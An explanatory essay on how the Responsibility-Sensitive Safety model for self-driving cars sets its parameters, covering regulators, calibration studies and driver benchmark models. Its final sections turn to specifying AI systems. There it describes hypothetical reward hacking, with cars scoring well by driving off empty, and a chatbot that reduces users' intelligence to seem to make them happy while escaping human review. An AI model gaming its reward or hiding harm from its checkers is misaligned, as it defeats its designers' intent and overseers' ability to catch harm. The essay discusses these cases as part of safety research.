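Certad and colleagues warn that three pedestrians are too few to be representative. The figure for vehicles looks better supported, but using it in RSS makes the safe distance absurdly short. With an a_max,brake of 2 m/s² and the other values from the worked example, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero at 50 km/h, and the corrected formula by Koopman and colleagues gives about 55 cm.

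No driver braked hard while the drone was recording the campus. A longer recording would probably include someone who did, and a much longer one might include a sports car making an emergency stop. The highest value can rise but not fall as the recording gets longer. Even with more data to inform the choice, a company that uses this method has to decide how long to record, or how rare an event must be to be excluded.

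### Numbers that regulators wrote down

A few regulators have put figures into law. IEEE's slides from January 2022 list two examples as the only ones at the time. The first is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. This limits how hard the automated car may brake in normal driving. The slides present it as a statement about what is reasonably foreseeable, but it doesn't specify how hard the car in front might brake.

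The second example, from Germany, is closer to what RSS requires. German rules for automated vehicles allow a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the other values from the worked example, this gives a safe distance of 58 m at 90 km/h. Anyone can then calculate the effect on road capacity. A lane at that spacing carries about 1,400 cars an hour, compared with 1,600 at 50 m.

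Regulation No. 157 also has a table of minimum following distances for automated cars travelling at up to 60 km/h. Some of its values are close to what RSS gives:

| Speed | UN minimum headway | UN minimum gap | RSS, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 8.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 18.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 25.0 m |

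The UN headway rises by a tenth of a second for every additional 10 km/h. This regular pattern looks more like an agreed convention than the result of measuring brakes. The headway works much like the driving instructor's two-second rule, but it is precise enough for an examiner to check. It includes no response times or braking rates, so governments could agree on it without agreeing on any of the RSS parameters.

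The regulation's test for cut-ins does state its assumptions. When a slower car moves into the lane, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

(closing speed) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula comes from the same physics as RSS. A car that closes on another at u m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of u²/12 metres to match the other car's speed. Dividing that gap by u gives u/12 seconds, the time to collision at which it must start braking. The formula adds 0.35 s for the delay before the brakes take effect. If an automated car doing 60 km/h meets a car cutting in at 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 s, or a gap of 8.7 m. The regulation requires the automated car to avoid a crash if the gap is longer than this, but allows for the possibility of a crash if it is shorter.

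Under these figures, a machine must react about twice as fast as the regulation's model of a careful human driver, but it need not brake as hard. Both are judgements about what is fair to demand, with the advantage that governments made them and anyone can read the regulation for free.

The UN later drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies mainly on a safety case and a benchmark like Britain's "careful and competent driver", instead of extending the table to every kind of road. This choice is understandable, because a table for lane keeping needs only a speed and a gap, while one for city streets would also need entries for obstacles such as joggers and parked buses.

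In December 2020, the US road safety agency NHTSA discussed RSS in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on automated driving. Agencies use such notices to ask for comments before drafting a rule, and this one set no parameter values. When IEEE's group listed the assumptions in existing regulations a year later, it had no American figure to include.

China went further and adopted the model itself, though a country can adopt the formulas without deciding how long the gap should be. The China ITS Alliance, which Intel's fact sheet describes as the standards body under the transport ministry, approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS, and the standard took effect in March 2021. Mobileye and Intel both announced the approval as a success for the model, but neither announcement gives a parameter value.

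### Companies or regulators

The case for letting companies choose is that they know their cars and can act quickly. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* points out that a machine, unlike a human driver, always knows its own reaction time and braking power. IEEE's group took more than two years to produce a list without numbers, and the UN table stops at 60 km/h. A manufacturer can change a value overnight if it finds that its cars brake poorly in the rain.

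This is a good argument for the response time ρ and the minimum braking a_min,brake, because they describe the company's own car and engineers can measine its capabilities. The engineers still have to decide how much of that braking passengers will put up with. The argument is much weaker for a_max,brake and for the limits on hidden pedestrians. A company's engineers may know more than anyone about how hard cars brake, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the people in the car ahead should accept.

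Companies also have an interest in how the parameters are set, because the values help determine who is responsible for a crash under RSS. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 90 km/h is 45 m behind another car, with the other values from the worked example, and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the self-driving car hits it at about 24 km/h. If a_max,brake is set at 8 m/s², the self-driving car was following too closely. If it is set at 7 m/s², the gap was long enough and the driver in front braked too hard. The lower value therefore benefits the manufacturer, whose cars can follow more closely, complete journeys faster and be held responsible for fewer crashes.

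Mobileye aims for its driving policy to have no failures. It can aim that high because it counts a crash as a failure only if its car caused it under RSS. Whoever sets the RSS assumptions therefore also decides which crashes count as failures in the company's safety statistics.

Mobileye denies that it designed RSS to make manufacturers immune to liability and calls the charge a misunderstanding. This defense has some merit. In its first paper on RSS, the company asked regulators to choose the parameter values, which suggests it didn't want to choose them itself. Courts also don't have to accept RSS, and a manufacturer whose cars kept hitting people would lose customers even if the cars complied with the formula. But Mobileye then sold hundreds of thousands of systems before regulators had responded, and customers can't easily compare parameter values they haven't seen.

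A company whose model becomes the standard can also gain because its engineers already understand the model and its products already use it. In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a rival model called the Safety Force Field, and Mobileye publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS. Nvidia presented its model as a separate design, based on a single principle that covers steering as well as braking. The two companies sell competing computers for self-driving cars, so both had a commercial interest in the dispute.

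Nvidia nevertheless joined the IEEE group that Weast chaired, along with Google, Uber and others. Including rivals is a reasonable safeguard against one company writing a standard for itself, and it seems to have worked, since the group didn't adopt RSS as the standard. Mobileye's filing still describes the group as one "that we lead", although IEEE lists Kevin Gay as its chair. People who want to join the group's mailing list contact Francesca Favaro, a safety researcher at Waymo.

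Competing companies can stop each other from gaining an advantage, but they are less useful as a safeguard for the public because they may all prefer a standard that lets them choose the parameter values. IEEE 2846 does leave those values out, though possibly for other reasons.

The group's members are organisations, and anyone who wants to read the finished standard has to buy it. Governments and universities took part, according to the group's slides, and IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* offers two companion papers for free, so the process wasn't secret. Still, someone who lives on a street lined with parked cars could write to the authority that sets the speed limit, but had no obvious way to tell the group how fast a self-driving car should pass those cars.

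Regulators may know too little about brakes, copy a figure from industry without understanding it, or choose such a cautious value that traffic slows down and people go back to driving themselves. A government may also set no numerical limits, as in Britain's draft principles, which leaves only the values that companies choose.

It would make sense to divide the work between manufacturers and regulators. Manufacturers could measure ρ and a_min,brake for their own cars, publish the results and let an examiner check them on a test track. Regulators could set a_max,brake and the limits assumed for hidden road users, after hearing from the companies and from people who share the road with their cars. Germany's 10 m/s² shows that a regulator can set at least one parameter. A company that thinks the extra 8 m wastes road space can say so publicly, and the ministry then has to explain why it disagrees.

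## Whether any parameter values match how people drive

A ministry that has to defend its value for a_max,brake might start with how people drive. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* seems to support this approach, since it says the model is designed to formalize "human judgment" so that self-driving cars can share the road with people. If the design works, some set of parameter values should make the formulas match human driving.

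A parameter value could match what drivers do, what they say is safe or what courts hold them to, and a value that matches one of these may well miss the others. At 108 km/h, driving instructors recommend a gap of 60 to 90 m, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers commonly leave much less than 45 m. A judge ruling on a 40 m gap might side with either the instructors or the drivers. Researchers have mostly measured what drivers do.

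### Fitting the formula to Los Angeles traffic

In *AV Safety Metrics* (2021), Elli, a data scientist at Intel, tried to find parameter values that match how people drive. The data came from three hours of drone recordings at two places on Los Angeles freeways, covering more than 30,000 vehicles. An episode of one vehicle following another counted as safety-critical if it involved braking at 4 m/s² or harder, and as safe otherwise. Only 0.15% of the episodes were safety-critical.

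A search program then looked for the response time, acceleration and two braking rates that minimized the difference between the RSS safe distance and the gaps drivers had left, added up over every vehicle at every moment. The distance fitted to the safe episodes also had to be at least as long as the gaps in the critical ones, so that the formula would class those gaps as too short. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as a way to calibrate RSS without relying on large numbers of collisions or near-collisions, which are rare.

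The fitted response time was 1.92 s, close to the 2 s that Intel had suggested for human drivers on common-sense grounds, but this match does not necessarily confirm Intel's value.

The program fitted four parameters to one distance, and different sets of values can give the same distance. At 90 km/h, the worked example's response time of 0.3 s and braking of 4 m/s² give a safe distance of 50 m, but so do a response time of 1 s and braking of 5.75 m/s². Recordings at other speeds help to separate the two sets, which give 18 m and 25 m respectively at 50 km/h. But drivers don't use the RSS formula to choose their gaps at any speed, so the 1.92 s may not be anyone's reaction time and may just be the value that makes the formula's distances resemble real ones.

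Formulas designed to imitate drivers don't fit perfectly either. *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers* tested five of them on 2,100 stretches of driving in Shanghai, and the best had an error of 24% on driving it hadn't been fitted to.

Elli then replaced the 1.92 s with 0.5 s, an assumed response time for an automated vehicle. With the other values from the worked example, this would cut the safe distance at 90 km/h from 117 m to 58 m. These distances only illustrate the size of the effect, because Elli's fit had its own values for the other parameters. The change makes sense if 1.92 s measures how long people take to react. If it is partly a by-product of the fitting, the change removes more than human reaction time, by an unknown amount.

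A safe distance fitted to ordinary gaps also has the problem that it reflects typical driving, whether or not typical driving is safe. Suppose five drivers at the same speed leave gaps of 20, 25, 30, 45 and 80 m. The distance with the smallest total difference from these gaps is the middle one, 30 m, so two of the five drivers are following too closely. If every driver follows 10 m closer, the fitted distance drops to 20 m, and the same two drivers are too close. Elli's condition about critical episodes can raise the fitted distance, but only as far as the gaps in those episodes require.

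The 4 m/s² cut-off is also a problem for RSS because it equals a_min,brake in the worked example, so a car making a proper response with those values would brake hard enough to count as safety-critical. Los Angeles drivers almost never braked that hard while following another vehicle. Either they rarely got into situations that RSS defines as dangerous, which is hard to believe on a Los Angeles freeway, or they responded more gently than RSS requires.

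Measuring how often ordinary drivers break the RSS distance requires choosing parameter values first. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found that a longer response time makes more of the same gaps count as violations.

### Doing better than Shanghai's drivers

A group of studies from Shanghai uses recordings of everyday driving. Xu, Wang and colleagues studied one car following another in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied cut-ins in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*.

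Liu and colleagues extracted 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision fell below 3 s. They rebuilt each one in a simulator and replaced the human driver with adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They ran the cruise control both with RSS and without it:

| Measure | RSS version compared with the human driver | RSS version compared with cruise control alone |
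|---|---|---|
| Average time to collision | 2.86 s longer | 0.94 s longer |
| Time spent close to a collision | 1.34 s shorter | 0.65 s shorter |
| The same, weighted by how close | 0.91 s² lower | 0.72 s² lower |

The cars with RSS were safer than the human drivers on every measure, but RSS accounted for only part of the improvement. Cruise control without RSS lengthened the average time to collision by 1.92 s, two-thirds of the total gain. RSS supplied nearly four-fifths of the improvement on the last measure, which gives most weight to the closest calls, where a safety rule ought to help.

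*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a larger set of 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than with the human driver. A controller that plans a short way ahead and uses a modified version of RSS raised the average shortest time to collision in most of these near-crashes from 1.65 s to 4.08 s.

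*Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in 8,000 trips. The researchers simulated those in which a pedestrian was crossing the road, because these were the most frequent and the most serious. In the simulations, RSS was safer than both the human drivers and ordinary automatic emergency braking, and it gave the smoothest driving.

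These results are good evidence that a car with RSS can handle dangerous moments better than the people who were in them, but poor evidence that RSS matches how people drive, because it brakes earlier than the drivers did. The recordings contain only what the drivers did, so they can't show whether the drivers would have agreed with the earlier braking after the scare, as Mobileye could plausibly argue.

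The pedestrian study also shows how a value judgement enters a calibration. Wang and colleagues set their search program to maximise the car's safety and minimise its conservatism. These goals conflict, so the program looks for a set of compromises in which neither goal can improve without hurting the other. For example, one setting might stop the car further from pedestrians, while another might get it down the street sooner. The data can rule out settings that are worse on both goals, but someone has to choose among the rest.

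The Shanghai results aren't fully independent of one another, either, because Xuesong Wang, a traffic safety researcher at Tongji University, co-wrote all four papers. They also don't show whether Shanghai needs different values from Los Angeles. Elli fitted RSS to the gaps people left, while the Shanghai researchers looked for values that performed better in conflicts, so a difference between their values could come from the method as easily as from the drivers. To test Weast's idea that each society has its own safe distance, researchers would have to use the same method in both cities.

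### What cautious values do to traffic

The Shanghai group (Chai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) also reports that RSS leads to considerable following distances, which reduce traffic efficiency. Hassanin and colleagues call the model overly conservative. Mobileye, by contrast, expects its own proposal for human-driven cars not to harm traffic flow.

Conflicting claims about how RSS affects traffic flow can both be right, because the effect depends on the parameters. Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 freeway simulation by Mattas and colleagues that compared traffic flow under RSS with human driving for various parameter values. Testing several sets of values is better than testing one, because a single result would reflect the chosen values as much as the model.

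By simple arithmetic, a lane of human drivers leaving 1.5 s gaps at 90 km/h carries about 2,100 cars an hour. If every car used the worked example's values with Elli's assumed response time of 0.5 s, the lane would carry about 1,400. With a response time of 1.92 s, it would carry about 740. A city wouldn't switch all at once, though. If one car in five used the 0.5 s version and the others drove as before, the lane would carry about 1,900, a loss of 9%.

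This arithmetic assumes that nobody changes lanes. A car that keeps 117 m from the next one leaves room for another to merge halfway, with 56 m in front of it and 56 m behind, which is more than the drivers around it are used to. If the cautious car drops back to restore its distance, it opens the same space for the next driver, and the car behind has to slow down each time. A model can be safe for the car's own passengers and still cause a good deal of braking and lane changing behind them.

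Hassanin and colleagues tried to shorten the distance without changing the braking rates. They replaced a_max,accel with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if the car was slowing down, and added a gap for when the cars are standing still. With Intel's suggested values, a car driving at a steady 90 km/h would then need 64 m instead of 89 m, not counting the standstill gap. In the simulations, the modified cars drove faster on average, with smaller gaps and more comfortable acceleration.

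The original proof covers a car that begins to accelerate just as the one in front begins to brake. The shorter, modified distance doesn't cover this case, so the engineers would have to guarantee in some other way that the car won't do it. Assuming so may be acceptable for a computer, which controls its own accelerator, but would be strange for a human driver.

Chai and colleagues instead changed when RSS intervenes. They compared two safety distances, based on different assumptions about how one car follows another, in simulations where the car in front suddenly slowed down. The better version, which took the vehicle's intentions into account, was about as safe as the original in most of the risky scenarios and allowed more efficient following. But RSS is supposed to hold in the worst case, so a version that is as safe only in most cases gives up part of that guarantee.

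### The UN's model drivers in real near-crashes

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few of the dangerous situations the parameters are meant for. Eleven driving datasets listed in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) total about 6,200 hours, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a figure of one fatal crash per million hours of human driving. The comparison is rough because an hour of drone footage covers many cars at once, but a researcher could still watch all the recordings and learn little about how people behave when a crash is seconds away.

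*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested, on near-crashes, the two driver models that UN Regulation No. 157 relies on to represent a "competent and careful" person. These are the "competent and careful" driver model and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). Neither is RSS, but both, like RSS, are formulas for good driving that may or may not match how good drivers behave.

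The near-crashes came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. Filtering its database had produced 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of them crashes. An earlier project reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It left out cases where the driver was distracted, and cases where the driver steered to avoid a crash, because the UN models can only brake. Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of the remaining cases well enough to use.

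For each event they worked out the paths of both cars from the video, then removed the human driver's reaction. From the moment the driver had started to brake, the simulated car kept a constant speed unless the model told it to slow down. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. These were the results with each model in control:

| Outcome | "Competent and careful" model | FSM |
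|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |

When the "competent and careful" model braked, it typically did so half a second after the human driver. At 90 km/h a car travels 12.5 m in that time. The FSM typically braked 0.7 s before the human driver, and in five events it braked more than 2 s before. In one of those events, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

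The first model brakes late because of how it detects a cut-in. It does not respond until the other car is 37.5 cm from the centre of its own lane, then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to begin braking. These delays are the same however fast the other car moves sideways. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.8 m wide, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s is 10 cm over the line when the model is ready to brake, while one swerving at 1.5 m/s is 1.25 m over. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly.

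Real drivers took account of urgency, which the model does not. In 63% of the events, they braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for the model. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed. They also point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the model's numbers, although a Japanese car industry document gives some background.

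The comparison somewhat favors the human drivers because it includes only near-crashes, which are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash. That choice of events guaranteed the humans a perfect record. The model might have prevented some of the crashes that other drivers did have, and Olleja and colleagues accept that future tests should include crashes. The volunteers were ordinary motorists who happened to be paying attention, and they were not selected for being especially careful or competent.

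Even so, the three crashes are a failure because of how the regulation uses the model. If the model crashes in a scenario, the guidance treats the crash as one a person couldn't have prevented, and an automated car may be excused for crashing there too. In these three cases an ordinary driver did prevent the crash, and even one such case is enough to show that the model can crash where a person wouldn't, however the sample was chosen.

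It is harder to say whether the FSM's early braking is a fault. Olleja and colleagues call the model overly careful and describe how this could distort a test. For example, a car in the next lane wobbles slightly towards you, as cars do, and you rightly ignore it. Two seconds later it swerves in and hits you. The FSM would have braked at the wobble and avoided the crash, so the test would class the crash as preventable by a careful human, even though no reasonable human would have prevented it. An automated car would then have to do better than the standard supposedly requires.

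A regulator might well want to require more than careful human driving, but it should then say so and defend the extra demand, instead of building it into a model labeled as human driving.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as handling a critical situation well. The first UN model brakes hard enough but detects fast cut-ins too late. The FSM detects nearly everything, including things that don't matter, and the survey warns that too much caution makes a car less able to make progress. On this evidence, neither model is both careful and competent in cut-ins, though the FSM comes closer if the purpose is to avoid collisions.

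### From what people do to what they ought to do

Suppose a better study found values that reproduced human driving exactly. A regulator would still need a reason to adopt them.

Common driving behaviour includes tailgating, which is a concern if RSS is calibrated to match it. Official figures reported by UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, show that insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded in motorway crashes in 2022, or 30%. Its share was 20% in 2010, and it has since overtaken inappropriate speed as the main cause. The rising share doesn't prove that gaps are shrinking, since speeding may have become less common. But if gaps were shrinking, a regulator who recalibrated RSS every year would keep shortening the legal distance, and drivers who had been too close would become compliant without changing how they drive.

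The fact that most close followers never crash is also weak evidence that their gaps are safe. If a driver is 37.5 m behind another car, with both travelling at 90 km/h, and she reacts within a second and brakes at 6 m/s², she can stop in time even if the car in front brakes at 7.9 m/s². If she takes two seconds to react because she was adjusting the radio, she is safe only if the car in front brakes at no more than 4.8 m/s². On a normal day it never brakes that hard, so she can learn very little about whether her gap is safe from years of driving without a crash. Researchers can likewise learn very little about this from three hours of drone footage.

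*SafeCast* (2025) goes furthest in using observed behaviour to set parameter values. It infers limits on acceleration and braking from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles, partly to avoid being too conservative, though it fixes the response time on highways at 0.8 s. This is sensible because its purpose is to predict where other vehicles will go, and a forecast for an aggressive driver should reflect aggressive driving. Using the same method to set rules for drivers would be perverse, because it would give the most reckless people the most lenient limits.

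Choosing values without regard to how people drive also causes problems, as the traffic arithmetic suggests. Koopman and colleagues warn that a car with overly conservative values may be safe but "quite annoying" to everyone else. Annoyed drivers overtake and cut in, and the car can't prevent crashes if nobody wants to ride in it. Drivers also rely on one another to behave in familiar ways, so a car that brakes for a good reason still creates a hazard if the drivers behind it can't see that reason.

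Recordings are probably best used to estimate the effects of a proposed value. If a ministry is considering an a_max,brake of 10 m/s², it can use recordings to count how many drivers already keep the resulting distance, and a simulation to estimate how traffic would change if some cars began to keep it. The ministry can then decide whether the extra safety is worth the delay, and it need not settle on 35 m just because most drivers follow at that distance.

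Mobileye's claim was about people's judgment, though, and the calibration studies provide little evidence about that. They measure the gap a driver kept, which may not be the gap she would call safe. A researcher could show people films of cars at various speeds and distances, ask which gaps are safe, and then look for RSS values that reproduce the answers. The instructor's two or three seconds is advice, not a measurement of opinion, and the British government's workshops asked people to describe careful driving in general. A survey of gaps would also help measure how vague the norm is. If nearly everyone accepted 70 m at 108 km/h, nearly everyone rejected 20 m and people split over 38 m, the borderline cases would lie somewhere around 38 m.

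The distance that courts require is harder to measure. The German crash records contain official verdicts that a distance was insufficient, but they leave out drivers who kept the same distance without crashing, and they don't give the gap in metres, so they can't supply a threshold. Finding the numbers that courts apply would require collecting judgments in which both the speed and the gap were known, including cases in which the court found that the driver had left enough room. Self-driving cars record both quantities all the time, so their crashes may eventually lead to such judgments, unless the manufacturers settle the cases out of court.

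## What carries over to specifications for AI systems

Developers of other AI systems also have to make vague words definite. A company might want its chatbot never to give advice that causes *harm*, its file-managing agent to show *reasonable caution* before deleting anything, and all its systems to stay under *human control*. Whether the RSS approach could work for these words depends on what made it work for "safe distance". The features below are inferred from how the model works, not taken from a list in the RSS paper.

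### What made the formula possible

Apart from its preset parameters, the safe-distance formula needs only the gap and both cars' speeds, which a car can measure. Harm is much harder to measure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with safety guarantees, considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone can depend on their health, their savings or what they do next. Human control is partly measurable. An engineer can time how long a system takes to stop after someone presses the off switch, but can't as easily tell whether the system talked anyone out of pressing it.

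Engineers can use physics to calculate the outcome from the car's measurements. For example, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s stops in 78 m regardless of who is driving. No equation predicts what a person will do with advice about her medication. The file-managing agent falls between these two cases, because an engineer can work out how a delete command will change a disk but not how losing the file will affect the business.

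The RSS rule for one car following another needs only four chosen numbers. A programmer could write an equally short rule for an AI agent, such as one that lets it delete a file without asking permission if the file has a backup less than 24 hours old and nobody has opened it for a year. But the agent may also send emails, make payments and change passwords, and each of these would need its own rule. RSS also needed extra rules for junctions and pedestrians, but a car can do little besides speed up, slow down and turn.

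RSS also lets a car consider other vehicles one at a time and obey the strictest limit. Some harms can't be assessed one person at a time. A navigation assistant that sends 5,000 drivers down a quiet street will jam it, even though sending any one of them there would be harmless. Duties to different people can also conflict. RSS's limits are compatible because it never requires a car to speed up for someone behind it, but an assistant can't obey two colleagues who give it opposite instructions.

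The RSS proof relies on braking to a stop as a fallback. A chatbot's apparent equivalent is refusing to answer, which is dangerous if the user is asking how to help someone who is choking. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that carries on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe either, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring a system to a safe state. Somebody has to check that such a state exists for each new use.

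RSS also needs assumptions about other people that a community can accept. Agreeing on a_max,brake has been hard, even though brakes and tyres limit the range of plausible values and the driver in front rarely wants a crash. Some users of AI systems, by contrast, try to make them fail. Someone who asks a chatbot how to open a lock may be a locksmith or a burglar, and no physical test can settle which of them a community should plan for.

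The features occur together mostly in narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. A chip that stops working on a fixed date gives people some control over the system running on it without anyone having to define "human control" first.

### What the authors of RSS wrote about alignment

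Three years after publishing RSS, the same researchers turned to *AI alignment*, the problem of getting a system to do what its designers really want and not only what they wrote down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that learn by trial and error. A *reward function* scores how they drive:

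R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c

The three parts score safety, usefulness and comfort, and the coefficients set their weights. A car loses points for crashing, for driving below the speed limit and for jerky movements. If the designers forget to include a term for carrying people, a car could leave its passengers behind, drive off empty at exactly the speed limit and still get a nearly perfect score.

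The paper doesn't mention RSS, and RSS wouldn't have prevented this failure, because cars can keep a safe distance from each other even when they are empty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a failure *strategic* if the system changes the world during training to score better, as the empty cars do. They call it *agnostic* if training doesn't change the world and the harm comes later. For example, self-driving cars might work as intended and put professional drivers out of a job. They consider only strategic failures an AI problem, because harmful side effects also come from things that aren't AI, such as cows and combustion engines.

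The paper proves that a program trained only on a fixed set of data is never strategic, because its answers can't change which examples it sees. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, which depend only on the examples and not on the program's answers. Such a program would count as non-strategic even if it learned to give dangerous medical advice.

For systems that learn by trial and error, they propose training in a simulator and having a person check the results. If she watches log(1/ν)/δ simulated runs and finds nothing wrong, she can be confident at level 1 − ν that at most a fraction δ of runs are bad. To be 95% confident that no more than one run in 100 is bad, she has to watch 300 runs, and for one in a million at the same confidence level, about three million. The same arithmetic led these researchers to call it naive to try to prove cars safe by counting miles.

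The person checking the system also has to recognise a bad run. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for making people happy, learns that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually makes its users less intelligent. Someone reading the conversations might notice only that the users were cheerful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it unsolved. They conclude that training a system by trial and error in the real world is unsafe, and that a reliable human check is probably achievable only for narrow uses.

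### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious. They argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, and that its developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof. The guarantee has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
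- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" doesn't cite RSS, and its driving example uses "rulebooks", which are sets of rules ranked by priority. The parallels between RSS and the paper's three components (a world model, a specification and a verifier) are therefore an inference, but they are close. The world model in RSS consists of the equations of motion and the assumptions about other drivers. The specification is that cars don't collide. Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X as the verifier.

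Both approaches also handle human unpredictability in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest defining a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe against all of them. RSS does this by assuming the front car may brake at any rate up to a_max,brake. Someone still has to define the set, and it is much harder to decide what a chatbot's users might do than how hard a car might brake.

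*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. RSS fits level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 4, a logical formula relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. At level 5, AI writes the specification and people check every part.

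Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, but they sketch a definition in an appendix. They assign each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation as a whole a *default utility* representing what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest, and he suffers heart damage that leaves him with a utility of 0.4. Telling him to go to hospital would have led to 0.9. The chatbot harmed him if the default is 0.8, the usual result of good medical care, but not if it is 0.3, the usual result of ignoring chest pain. The definition of harm is exact only after somebody has chosen the default, much as the RSS safe distance is exact only after somebody has chosen a_max,brake. Dalrymple and colleagues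 call their definition just a starting point.

They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it isn't under pressure to keep improving its score. A car satisfies RSS whenever its gap is long enough, whether or not it carries passengers, but the cars in the 2020 example could still gain points by leaving their passengers behind.

They also argue that written specifications make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read and challenge them. The history of RSS suggests that publishing a formula isn't enough. Anyone can read the RSS formula for safe distance, but the parameter values used in Mobileye's cars don't appear to be public.

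### Objections to proving AI safe

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that some of the necessary world models are far out of reach. He says one kind of proposal would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA is. He is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He also argues that offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

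In biology, too, the difficulty of proving a system safe depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier projects. That is plausible if the specification is a list of known pathogens, because a program can compare each order with the list. But the list doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has thought of, a problem Waismann called open texture. Ruling out *all* dangerous sequences would require the knowledge of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

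One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues to doubts about world models is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps still gives about a 90% chance that the system stays safe. That may be useful, but most people expect much more certainty from a proof.

They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. RSS supports this reply, because Koopman and colleagues had the original formula to check and could therefore find the crash it missed.

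A third reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might be a neural network that nobody can understand, so people couldn't use it to check a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that accuracy and understandability may conflict.

They also expected AI to do much of the proving. AI models have become far better at mathematics since 2024, so the specification now looks like a bigger obstacle than the proof.

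Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use strict definitions to prove a limit instead of a guarantee. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three.

As with RSS, the theorem is about the terms as defined. Under this definition, a program that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas can be safe, and one that gets a single date wrong is unsafe. In Fine's terms, the definition isn't an admissible way to make "safe" precise, because it changes how clear cases are classified. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a highly capable system that is safe in the ordinary sense.

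### A threshold in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches a number to a vague term, "high impact capabilities". General-purpose models with such capabilities are classed as posing "systemic risk" and are subject to extra duties. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), according to *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the rule as amended to 27 July 2026. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many.

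The rule and a_max,brake are each a single number that makes a vague legal or moral idea usable, and someone has to keep each number up to date. The rule has nothing to do with driving, though, and the comparison is an inference.

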